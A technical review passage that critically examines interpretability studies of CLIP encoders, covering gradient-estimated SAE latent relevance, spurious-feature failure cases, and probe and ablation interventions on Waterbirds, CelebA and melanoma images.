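To test directly which latents produced Joseph and colleagues' gains, one could zero each latent separately on each image and rerun the rest of the encoder. In a middle layer of ViT-L/14, an image has 257 tokens, and an SAE might activate 64 latents on each, so this could take thousands of reruns per image. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate each latent's effect using one forward and one backward pass through the model. They call this estimate the latent's relevance to a prediction and use it to search for features that CLIP relies on unexpectedly.

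### From ablation to a gradient

Let y be the cosine between the image embedding u and the embedding w of a prompt. The quantity to estimate is the drop in y when latent j goes to zero:

Rⱼ = y − (y with aⱼ = 0)

If y followed a straight line as aⱼ fell to zero, the drop would equal the slope of that line times the distance travelled. The distance is aⱼ and the slope is the derivative of y with respect to aⱼ, so

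Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all the latents in one backward pass. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) describes the same shortcut for language models, where it is used to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a similar prompt. The SAE's offset and error term stay in the vector, so the estimate corresponds to an ablation that keeps the error. A latent that is inactive on the image gets a relevance of zero.

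Dreyer and colleagues apply the method to the class token after the last transformer layer. Only a normalization step (LayerNorm) and a linear projection follow, and at most 64 latents are active, so measuring each one's exact effect by zeroing it would also have taken little compute. The compute saved would matter much more in earlier layers, where they did not test the method.

### The correction to the logit lens

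The logit lens is a simpler way to relate a latent to an output. It sends the latent's direction alone through the remaining steps and takes the cosine between the result and the text embedding. This gives one score per latent and prompt, which is the same for every image.

Dreyer and colleagues work out the derivative to show what this score leaves out. In the simple case where the SAE decomposes u itself and every direction vⱼ has length one, the estimate is

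Rⱼ ≈ (aⱼ / ‖u‖) × [cos(vⱼ, w) − y cos(vⱼ, u)]

LayerNorm multiplies this by another positive factor, as long as its constant offset is small. The first term in the brackets is the logit lens score, and the factor outside them measures how strong the latent is in this image. The second term corrects for length, because increasing a latent lengthens the embedding as well as turning it, and the cosine divides by length. If the image already matches the prompt well and the latent points mostly along the embedding, increasing the latent can lower the cosine.

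The duck in the forest gives an example. Its embedding is (2, 1.5), the text vector for "landbird" is (0.6, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.96. Suppose that 0.2 of the 2 units of waterbird shape come from a separate "beak" latent with direction (1, 0). Its logit lens score for "landbird" is 0.6, so the beak seems to support the wrong answer. The correction is 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768, which gives

R ≈ (0.2 / 2.5) × (0.6 − 0.768) = −0.0134

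The negative sign means that zeroing the beak latent should raise the landbird cosine, and it does, from 0.960 to 0.973, a change of 0.0131. Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation would still have given the wrong sign.

The cosine does not depend on the embedding's length, so the relevances of all the latents, the offset and the error add up to zero, apart from the effect of LayerNorm's offset. A latent's relevance is therefore not its share of the score. The correction depends on the prompt only through the score y, so it nearly cancels when comparing two classes with almost the same score. In that case, activation times the difference in logit lens scores is nearly as informative as the full estimate.

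### Deletion and insertion

To validate the ranking, Dreyer and colleagues used ViT-L/14 and 50 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, all of them animals, with the class name as the prompt. In the deletion test, they zeroed the ten most relevant latents one after another and recorded how fast the cosine fell. In the insertion test, they started with every latent at zero and restored them in order of relevance. They compared activation times gradient with five alternatives and repeated the comparison on other CLIP models.

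| Ranking | What it uses | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | Strength, prompt and the other latents | Fastest fall and fastest recovery on ViT-L/14 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient at 10 points instead of one | Similar, and generally best when many latents are deleted |
| Activation × logit lens | Strength and prompt | Similar in deletion, often worse in insertion |
| Logit lens | Prompt only | Worse, because it ignores strength |
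| Activation | Strength only | Limited, especially in the first steps |
| Random order of active latents | Nothing | Worst |

When latents were ranked by activation alone, the first deletion step behaved oddly in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. This suggests that a very active latent can contribute nothing to the class score or even lower it, so a model may encode a feature without using it to support its prediction.

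Dreyer and colleagues also averaged relevance over a class's images and deleted the same latents from all of them, which worked. When they averaged over 500 random images instead, every ranking that needs reference images got much worse, and the plain logit lens did best. A latent's relevance to one class therefore isn't a general measure of its importance.

The random control here is harder to beat than the one in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments, because it uses only active latents. But the test measures the correct class's score and doesn't count how many predictions change. It also leaves out the most informative comparison, a ranking of latents by the exact effect of ablating each one alone. A good result also doesn't require a sparse dictionary. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses concept directions with dense activations, and reports that removing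 the ten most influential concepts lowered the predicted class's score much more than removing ten random ones.

Guo and colleagues tested individual estimates directly in language models by comparing gradient predictions with real ablations of single latents in four combinations of model and SAE. The prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. Sets of latents chosen by estimated effect also changed the output on new prompts more than sets chosen by correlation or similar statistics. Joseph and colleagues selected latents using a statistic of that kind, so some of the small effects they found may reflect a poor choice of latents.

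### Where a linear estimate fails

The estimate worked for the duck's beak because the beak is a small part of the embedding. Zeroing the whole waterbird shape (2 units) lowers the landbird cosine from 0.96 to 0.80, but the same formula gives −0.134, which predicts a rise. Removing a little of the shape turns the embedding towards the landbird text vector, but removing all of it turns the embedding well past that vector. So the estimate is least reliable for latents that make up much of the embedding, and these are often near the top of the ranking.

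In earlier layers, the estimates can also be wrong because later units saturate. Suppose two latents each contribute 0.9 to a later unit whose output can't exceed 1. Their total is 1.8, so a small change in either has no effect, and both get an estimate of zero. But zeroing one lowers the unit's output from 1 to 0.9, and zeroing both lowers it to 0. If each contributed 1 or more, zeroing only one would leave the output at 1, so single ablation would miss their effect too.

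A milder version of this problem occurs when the duck's land background is split across four latents. Each latent gets a quarter of the relevance, so all four may rank below a latent that matters less than the whole background.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two sources of false negatives when estimating effects in language models. One is saturation in the attention weights. The other occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either effect can make the total look far too small. They recommend using the estimate only to decide which components to test first, and then running the real interventions.

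These estimates can have large errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated effects with those measured by real interventions in language models, mostly on attention heads. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimate. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion reduced the error in 13 of 14 cases and more than doubled it in the other. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship between estimated and real effects, with an R² of 0.27.

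CLIP's final class token should be an easier case, since no attention or MLP layers follow it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the estimates for single latents were also much more accurate than these figures suggest, perhaps because zeroing one latent is usually a smaller change than replacing the output of a whole attention head.

### Two searches for unexpected reliance

In their first search, Dreyer and colleagues looked for latents with high relevance that matched none of the labels a user would expect. To measure the match, they embedded a latent's top images with MobileCLIP, a separate small model, and averaged the embeddings. They took the cosine between this average and each label's embedding, then subtracted the cosine with an empty prompt. The labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They found latents for clip art, video game graphics, image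 captions, watermarks, the letter O and car logos.

In practice, though, they selected these latents by activation instead of relevance, requiring an average activation above 3.0 on each latent's top 20 images. They justify this by noting that activation doesn't depend on a particular prompt. But the search only found a watermark latent that is strongly active on some images, and didn't test whether any classification depends on it. Ranking latents by activation alone was also one of the weaker methods in their deletion test.

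The second search does use relevance, and looks for images on which a latent matters more than usual for a class. They ran it on ViT-B/16:

1. For each ImageNet class, compute every latent's relevance to the class name on about 200 images of that class, and record the mean and standard deviation.
2. Find images of other things that also score highly for the class name, meaning no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the class's own average score.
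3. On those images, flag latents whose relevance is more than three standard deviations above their mean for the class, if they have at least ten nonzero activations.
4. Inspect the flagged latents by hand.

If an image of a construction crane scores highly for "crane", the bird, a latent for machinery would stand out because it contributes almost nothing to the "crane" score on photographs of the bird.

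A threshold of three standard deviations is often lenient for sparse latents. Suppose a latent has relevance r on one of the 200 class images and contributes nothing on the rest. Its mean is then 0.005r and its standard deviation about 0.07r. Any other image on which it has relevance r is about 14 standard deviations above the mean, even if r is tiny. The threshold therefore measures how unusual a contribution is, not how large. Dreyer and colleagues note that the threshold assumes roughly normal scores or a large enough sample, but a larger sample wouldn't make the individual scores normal.

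### The failure cases

According to the appendix, the search produced 232 failure cases: 76 from words with several meanings, 78 from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 from text in images, and 57 from spurious correlations. The first two types account for two thirds of the cases and are mostly failures of the prompt. For example, a construction crane does match the word "crane", and the encoder has represented it correctly.

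It is also unclear how many of the 57 spurious correlations the search found. The test set for spurious correlations includes 50 known ImageNet artifacts from earlier work by Neuhaus and colleagues, and some of these appear in the appendix's examples. If the 57 include those 50, the search found only seven new ones. But the main text attributes more than 220 cases to the search, which would mean the 50 are counted separately.

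Dreyer and colleagues then turned the cases into a benchmark. For each case, they collected high-scoring images on which the flagged latent was strongly active, and measured how well different classifiers separated them from true images of the class. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true image scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

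They tested whether better prompts help, either by averaging the text embeddings of templates such as "an image of a…" or by using ImageNet's full class description instead of the short name. The table gives the change in AUROC, with standard errors.

| Type of failure | Cases | Templates | Full description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
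| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Fuller descriptions help with ambiguity. For text in the image, each change alone improves results by less than two standard errors, but both together give a clear improvement. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt dilutes the effect of a short written word. Neither change helps with spurious correlations. These prompts don't mention the spurious feature, so this is consistent with the earlier CelebA result, in which adding the spurious attribute to the prompt raised worst-group accuracy a lot.

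### Text prompts compared with linear classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same image embeddings. Text prompts separated true images from spurious ones better than these classifiers did, but were significantly worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. A plausible reason is that a linear classifier learns from labelled photographs, so it never has to interpret a word like "crane" but can learn any accidental correlation in them.

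How the test images were chosen may explain part of both results. The search picked images that already scored highly under text prompts, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage on what it found. The 50 known artifacts came from a search for features that mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet, so they may put the linear classifiers at a disadvantage instead.

Other comparisons have different results. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) finds that the spurious features in its CounterAnimal test set affect many kinds of CLIP models but have little influence on models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet models are separate networks, not linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings, so the two findings could both be right. A version of Dai and Joshi's paper with a slightly different title, *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations*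 (2024), describes CLIP's text embeddings as contaminated and linear probing as sufficient to extract the key features. But on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré's linear probe had much lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. These results don't support a general claim that text prompts resist spurious features better, because the outcome depends on which correlations the probe's training data contains and how the test images were selected.

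Dreyer and colleagues also report that larger CLIP models did better on the benchmark. Greater size may well help, but the researchers selected failure cases that fooled ViT-B/16, which gives any other model an advantage.

### What the failure cases leave open

The 232 cases can't show how common reliance on spurious features is, whether measured by the share of latents that matter or the share of images affected. The search covered only latents with unusually high relevance on images with unusually high scores, and Dreyer and colleagues don't report how many flagged latents they rejected on inspection. Each case pairs a latent with a class name, so one latent could account for several cases.

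It is also uncertain how many of the cases involve a wrong prediction. Relevance explains an image's score for one class name, and AUROC compares different images' scores for that name, but CLIP's prediction is the class name that scores highest for a single image. A photograph could score highly for the wrong class because of a watermark and still score higher for the right one. Counting the mistakes that a latent causes would require zeroing it on these images and checking how many predictions change.

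Inspecting latents by hand adds some uncertainty. The inspectors knew that the search had flagged each latent as suspicious, and they judged what it represents from only a small set of strongly activating images. The paper's strongest evidence that a spurious feature changes classifications comes from its melanoma study, in which Dreyer and colleagues altered the suspected feature in the images and measured a linear probe's accuracy.

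## Linear probes on skin lesions and birds

A linear probe learns its weights from labelled images, so it can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't affect any text prompt's score, as in the earlier example of the stock agency's watermark.

### Why a probe may prefer the background

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes a probe's reliance on the background, even when the bird is also visible, to how much each feature varies. Correlation alone doesn't explain this preference.

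Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. Bird shape is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and background is +3 for water and −3 for land. In the training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so either coordinate identifies the class perfectly. A probe with a weak penalty on large weights, and no intercept, ends up near the smallest weights that classify every training image with a fixed margin. That means making w₁² + w₂² as small as possible while keeping

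w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1

The solution gives shape a weight of 0.1 and background a weight of 0.3. A waterbird on land scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as a landbird. The background gets three times the weight only because its values are three times as large.

Adding one waterbird on land to the training set may not fix this. It would force the probe to switch to shape alone if there were only two coordinates, but real embeddings have hundreds, and the new image will differ from the rest in some incidental way. If its value is 3 on a coordinate where every other image has 0, the smallest weights are 0.36 for shape, 0.21 for background and 0.43 for the incidental coordinate. The probe has then memorized the exception, and another waterbird on land still scores about −0.3. The Waterbirds training set has so few waterbirds on land that a probe could memorize many of them in this way.

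In general, if a direction has variance λ across the training images, a weight w on it makes its contribution to the score vary by v = w√λ. The penalty on that weight is

w² = v² / λ

so the same influence costs less along a direction with more variance. Holstege and colleagues removed this advantage by whitening the data, which rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, although it adds no information about birds or backgrounds. They used an ordinary image network fine-tuned on the benchmark, not CLIP. On a text benchmark whitening made no significant difference, perhaps because the spurious feature there, the presence of negation words, doesn't have unusually high variance.

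In Waterbirds, a feature's usefulness can also change greatly between training and testing. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, chosen from 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. SpLiCE therefore works like an SAE whose latents are already named. In the training images, the average weight on "bamboo" is 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds, a ratio of 28. In the test images, the averages are 0.010 and 0.008. A probe trained on the training images is therefore likely to treat bamboo as evidence of a landbird, even though it is almost no evidence in the test images.

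### Redness and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a medical task. They trained a probe to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using WhyLesionCLIP's embeddings of 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others. They used their attribution method to rank the latents of an SAE trained on skin lesion images by their influence on the probe. Two of the top-ranked latents respond to a red or pink hue, which the researchers describe as a background artifact. On average, these latents account for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance to the probe's output.

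To test whether redness matters, they doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum a pixel can have:

| Test images | Accuracy on melanomas | Accuracy on other lesions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Red doubled | 59.9% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

The standard errors are all below 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the changes. The average hardly falls, which means reddening the images mostly makes the probe answer "not melanoma" more often and has less effect on its ability to tell melanomas from other lesions. This is still dangerous, because the probe now misses 40% of melanomas instead of 20%.

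This shows that the probe depends on how red the picture is, but not that the redness has to be in the background, since the edit also reddens the lesion. The edit also raises any red value above half the maximum to the maximum, so on pink or pale skin it can erase differences in the red channel that help to show the lesion's outline.

As with inserting watermarks, reddening the image can't show which latents cause the effect. The relevance scores are for the two hue latents, but they are estimates, and a share of relevance can't be converted into a number of missed melanomas. Holding both latents at their original values while reddening the image would show how much of the 20.6-point loss they cause.

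Instead, Dreyer and colleagues retrained the probe so that it would rely less on redness. They took images of other lesions and compared those on which one of the hue latents was strongly active (above 2.5, about two standard deviations over its mean) with those on which it was weak (below 1.0). The difference between the two average embeddings gave them a "red" direction u. During training, they replaced each embedding x with

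x + α (p − 0.5) u

where p is a random number between 0 and 1 and α sets the strength. This adds α (p − 0.5)(w · u) to the score of a probe with weights w. The added term has nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the probe can reduce its training error by making w · u smaller. With α at 0.5, the noise never exceeds a quarter of u in either direction.

Doubling the red now lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (standard error 2.0) instead of 20.6. Stronger noise reduced the effect further. Both probes used the same encoder, so a reddened image had the same embedding and active latents for both. Three quarters of the loss therefore came from probe weights that a different training procedure could avoid. This is good evidence that the encoder's representation of redness did little harm unless a probe relied on it.

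The retraining is weaker evidence about the latent itself. The direction u is a difference between groups of images, not the latent's decoder direction, so it includes anything else that distinguishes redder photographs from paler ones, such as skin tone or the camera. The retrained probe also still used the latent. The relevance of both hue latents fell, but the one used to define u changed from evidence against melanoma to evidence for it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this medically valid if the latent is responding to redness in the lesion itself, which they did not establish.

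### Removing the land from a Waterbirds probe

Bhalla and colleagues trained a probe for Waterbirds on SpLiCE's word weights, then removed dictionary features from its input by zeroing the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%.

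Reconstruction error can't have caused this change, because the probe never receives the part of the embedding that the words don't capture, before or after the edit. For the same reason, the result is limited evidence about CLIP itself. SpLiCE's reconstructions have fairly low cosine similarity to the original embeddings, and a probe trained on the full embedding could use background information that no word captures.

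The edits also seem fairly specific. In a separate test on CelebA, removing the words for glasses lowered a probe's accuracy from 88% to 59% at detecting glasses, but only from 89% to 85% at classifying gender.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, report a larger gain with cross-layer transcoders, which here predict the output of each layer's MLP from sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones:

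ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

The features zₗ come from the input of the MLP in layer l. The matrices D are fixed after training, so they describe how a feature in one layer feeds into later layers on any image. The transcoder for CLIP ViT-B/32 had a dictionary of 6,144 features.

To find the background features, Chen and colleagues used gradient-based attribution to list the features that influence the probe's output on training images with water backgrounds, and made a second list for land backgrounds. They assumed that features on both lists identify the bird and that features on only one list represent the background, so they set each of the latter to its average value. No one has to pick out words like "bamboo" with this method, but it does require knowing the background of each training image.

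The assumption is doubtful for the same reason as in the zero-shot experiments. Bird type and background nearly always go together in the training images, so a feature for webbed feet could easily appear only on the water list.

The table gives the results for the two groups that Chen and colleagues report. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on land, if only the threshold had moved |
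|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% | 48% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% | 37% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% | 55% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% | 55% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% | – |

On the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the transcoder gained nearly 150 correct answers, far too many to be due to chance. The BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of fixing the number for each input, gained about 50 correct answers.

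### Two groups are not enough

Both reported groups have land backgrounds, so an intervention that removes the influence of land takes roughly the same amount of "landbird" evidence away from every image in them. Lowering the probe's threshold for answering "waterbird" has the same effect without removing any feature, so it is almost impossible to tell the two explanations apart from these groups alone.

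The last column estimates the effect of moving the threshold alone. It assumes that the probe's scores are normally distributed in each group, with the same spread. A drop from 98% to 95% on landbirds then corresponds to moving the threshold by 0.41 standard deviations. The same move would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 64%, which is 16 of the 23 points gained with the transcoder. Because the published accuracies have only two digits, the 64% could be anywhere from 58% to 70% under this assumption. For the BatchTopK SAE, the threshold accounts for nearly the whole gain.

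On these groups, the ordinary SAE is the only intervention that clearly made the probe better at telling the birds apart. Its five-point gain is the smallest in the table, but it came without any loss on landbirds, and moving a threshold can't help one of these groups without hurting the other.

Results for the two missing groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, would help show whether the transcoder removed the background's influence or just made the probe predict "waterbird" more often. If it removed the background's influence, accuracy should rise for landbirds on water and fall slightly for waterbirds on water, because the water would no longer push the probe towards "waterbird". If it just made the probe predict "waterbird" more often, the opposite should happen. Without those groups, 71% may not be the worst-group accuracy, since landbirds on water are also rare in training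 and a general shift towards "waterbird" could have pushed their accuracy below 71%.

### A control that does harm

In the random control, Chen and colleagues drew the same number of features from the highly active ones. This control is much tougher than the one in the zero-shot experiments, which used random latents, most of them probably inactive. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 26 points, to 22%.

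This random set pushed the probe towards "landbird", so the transcoder's gain can't be explained simply by saying that setting many active features to their averages pushes the probe towards "waterbird" whatever the features are. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold move that lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 22% would raise accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 99.7%, consistent with the reported 100%. The damage therefore looks like a strong general shift towards "landbird".

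A plausible cause is that averaging out active features leaves an image with less evidence for either class. Landbirds make up about 77% of the training images, so a probe may predict "landbird" when the evidence is weak. However, Chen and colleagues don't report whether they balanced the classes when training the probe.

Ablating an arbitrary set of active features in the control lowered this group's accuracy by 26 points, so the 23-point gain in the main result is not remarkable for its size alone. Its direction matters more, but one random set can't show how often other sets would also raise accuracy. In a separate ImageNet test on CLIP, ablating random features raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, so random ablations don't always lower it. Repeating the Waterbirds control with many random sets would show how unusual a 23-point gain is.

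The random sets should also leave out features that appear on both the water and land lists. The transcoder method keeps those features because they are supposed to identify the bird, but the random control could remove them. Some of the gap between 71% and 22% may therefore come from keeping the bird features rather than from finding the background.

The starting point is also in some doubt. The rows for the unmodified probe and for SpLiCE exactly match the figures of Bhalla and colleagues in both groups, so Chen and colleagues may have copied them from there. If so, the 48% belongs to a probe on SpLiCE's word weights, while the transcoder edited a probe on CLIP's final-layer representation, and part of the 23-point difference could come from using two different probes. Probes on Waterbirds do vary that much. The one that Zhang and Ré trained on CLIP embeddings scored 7.9% in its worst group.

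### Ablating graffiti in an ImageNet classifier

The experiments on birds removed whole sets of features, so they can't show what any single feature does. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a test with a single latent per class, but in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels rather than in CLIP. That model's encoder and final linear layer learned from the same labelled images, so both could adapt to the same accidental correlations, whereas a probe on CLIP can only reweight what the encoder already represents.

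A residual replacement model maps the network by replacing the activations at every layer with SAE latents and using gradients to estimate how strongly each latent affects those in the next layer. For freight cars, the map shows latents for graffiti, containers and wheels feeding into a "freight car" latent one layer later. Graffiti is a spurious feature because it is common on freight cars in ImageNet but also appears on other things, such as walls.

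The researchers drew such maps for seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already linked to spurious features. For each class, they used one image, kept the three most important latents in each layer, and picked out the spurious one by hand. Besides graffiti, the seven latents included bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas, water jets for fireboats and tennis courts or players for rackets. They then ablated these latents and measured how well the class score separated real examples from images that show only the spurious feature:

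| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC over the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Spurious latents ablated | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

SpuFix, an existing method, looks for spurious features in all the training images of a class. Ablating one latent per class, found from one image, achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is more direct evidence than the melanoma study gives for its hue latents, because ablating the latents themselves changed the class scores in the expected direction.

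The comparison has no control that ablates other latents of similar importance, such as the one for wheels. Ablating the wheel latent might also lower the "freight car" score of a wall with graffiti, but it should lower the scores of real freight cars at least as much. This control would show whether the improvement depends on choosing the spurious latent.

The nearly unchanged ImageNet accuracy is also compatible with a large drop in accuracy on the seven classes. The validation set has 50 images per class, so these classes account for only 350 of its 50,000 images. An overall loss of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 images. If all of those were in the seven classes, the ablation would have lowered accuracy on them by about 14 points.

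## Removing gender and background features without labels

Chen and colleagues had to know the background of every training image to find background features for the Waterbirds probe. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) describes a method that needs no such labels, called DIAL ("Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal"). The user supplies image embeddings and the names of the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female". A variant, DIAL+, doesn't need the names either.

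With ViT-L/14, DIAL raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 73.35% to 85.24% on CelebA and from 31.93% to 68.69% on Waterbirds. These gains are larger than those Joseph and colleagues got by zeroing latents in a smaller encoder. But DIAL combines several operations, so it is harder to tell what any one latent contributed.

### From odd images to a subspace

DIAL starts by looking for images that sit oddly with their predicted class. CLIP's zero-shot predictions stand in for the true labels. For each class c, DIAL computes a centroid

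μ_c = (1 − w) m_c + w t_c

where m_c is the average embedding of the images predicted as c, t_c is the text embedding of the class, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. DIAL flags an image if another class's centroid is closer, or if its nearest neighbours mostly have a different predicted class. It would flag a duck that CLIP calls a landbird but whose embedding lies among those of predicted waterbirds. On CelebA, w is 1, so the centroids are just the text embeddings. The closest one is then always the predicted class, and only the neighbours can flag an image.

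Next, DIAL scores the latents. It splits the images by whether CLIP matches them to a prompt such as "a photo of a male" or to its negation. The score of latent j for the attribute is

Sⱼ = (mean of aⱼ with the attribute − mean of aⱼ without it) × cos(vⱼ, t)

where t is the attribute's text embedding. DIAL keeps the highest-scoring latents, ignoring sign, until they account for a share α of the total. With ViT-L/14, α was 0.3 on CelebA and 0.65 on Waterbirds.

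Finally, DIAL discards the latents whose directions fit worst with the rest of the set, and finds perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of Q, that span the others. It replaces the reconstruction x̂ of each flagged image with

x̂ − λ Q Qᵀ x̂

Here λ sets how much of the subspace to remove, 0.6 on CelebA and 0.9 on Waterbirds.

A search picks these settings without labels by looking for those that leave the flagged images about equally similar to the two attribute names. This criterion tests whether gender has been removed, but not whether hair colour has been preserved. Yalavarthi and colleagues also used different search ranges for different datasets and encoders, which leaves some room for human judgement.

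### Finding influential latents by flipping predictions

DIAL+ uses single-latent ablations instead of attribute names to choose which latents to remove. For each image, it zeroes each latent in turn and calls the latent influential if the predicted class changes. It then counts how often each latent is influential among the flagged images, and projects out the most frequent ones. Each ablated prediction is compared with the prediction from the intact reconstruction, so the reconstruction error can't cause the change in class.

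With two classes, zeroing a latent can flip a prediction only if the latent favoured the class that CLIP chose. CLIP calls the duck in the forest a "landbird", so zeroing the land-background latent flips the answer but zeroing the waterbird-shape latent doesn't. If CLIP is wrong about most flagged images, then the influential latents are mostly those that contributed to its mistakes. But on flagged images that CLIP got right, the same count includes legitimate features of the bird. Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report how many latents flipped any prediction.

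### Where the gains went

| Benchmark and encoder | Unmodified, average / worst group | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 81.20% / 73.35% | 86.87% / 85.24% | 86.54% / 85.15% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 84.27% / 78.89% | 85.54% / 83.47% | 85.28% / 83.42% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 83.72% / 31.93% | 82.6% / 68.69% | 82.25% / 69.18% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 68.48% / 41.37% | 71.88% / 52.82% | 68.48% / 42.26% |

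With ViT-L/14, the worst group in the CelebA hair-colour task must have been larger than the test set's 180 blond men, the group one might expect to be worst, because neither 73.35% nor 85.24% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 180. We can therefore infer little about blond men from the 12-point gain.

The worst group on Waterbirds can also be identified from its accuracy, because each waterbird group has 642 test images and each landbird group has 2,255. After DIAL+ with ViT-L/14, the worst group scored 69.18%, which matches 1,560 of 2,255 but no whole number out of 642, so it was a landbird group. Before the edit, the worst group scored 31.93%. It must have been a waterbird group if the average counts every image equally, because a landbird group with that accuracy would have kept the average below 74%.

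On that assumption, DIAL+ increased total errors from 943 to about 1,028, and 695 of these were in one landbird group that had at most 506 errors before. Part of the gain therefore came from the model answering "waterbird" more often. DIAL has the same problem, because its average also fell and the other three groups together must have lost at least 300 correct answers.

With ViT-B/32, landbirds were the worst group throughout. DIAL classified 258 more of the 2,255 landbirds correctly, but DIAL+ gained only 20 and left average accuracy unchanged. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture, which may explain why DIAL did less well here than on CelebA. DIAL+ doesn't use a description, so its small gain is more likely due to the SAE splitting the background over several latents, as in the earlier duck example.

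The 37-point Waterbirds gain with ViT-L/14 is also the largest for any encoder tested. DIAL gained between 5 and 19 points with three others. Changing just the text vectors can do nearly as well. Ideal Words, which averages prompts that combine each class with each background, reached 64.17% in the worst group with ViT-L/14 and 60.28% with ViT-B/32, where it did better than DIAL.

Nearly half of the Waterbirds gain also depends on which images DIAL edits. When Yalavarthi and colleagues applied the projection to every image, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 51.56%, compared with 69.18% when they applied it only to flagged images. The flagging itself carries information about the right answer, because it picks images whose neighbours or centroid favour the other class. A useful control would be to switch the prediction on every flagged image and leave the embeddings alone. If that worked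 about as well, the SAE would be contributing little.

On medical images, accuracy on the worst group rose from 42.21% to 68.42% for skin lesions and from 44.83% to 48.28% for COVID-19 scans. The COVID-19 figures match 13 and 14 correct out of 29, so that gain may come from a single scan.

### Why projection beat zeroing

Yalavarthi and colleagues also found projection much more effective than zeroing the same kind of latents. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind spurious latents that the selection missed, while projection removes whatever lies in the same subspace. In language models, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also uses projection, because one concept can be split across several latents.

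The same property means that projection can also remove legitimate information. ViT-L/14's embedding has 768 dimensions. Projecting out 100 random directions would remove about 13% of an embedding's squared length on average, and 300 would remove about 39%. For Waterbirds, DIAL selects enough of the dictionary's 6,144 latents to cover 65% of the total score, but the paper doesn't report how many that is. If the number is in the hundreds, the projection probably removes a lot of information about the birds too.

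It is also unclear which vector DIAL edits. In the description of the method, DIAL projects the SAE's reconstruction, but in the pseudocode for the parameter search, it projects the original embedding. Projecting the original embedding could also remove background information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative comparison on CelebA with CLIP ViT-B/16. They used reference images labelled by gender to select the latents whose activations differed most between men and women, then removed gender in several ways. They measured how much the gender mix of retrieved images differed from that of the whole dataset (KL divergence, where 0 is no difference), and how well CLIP could still classify hair colour in the group where it did worst (AUROC).

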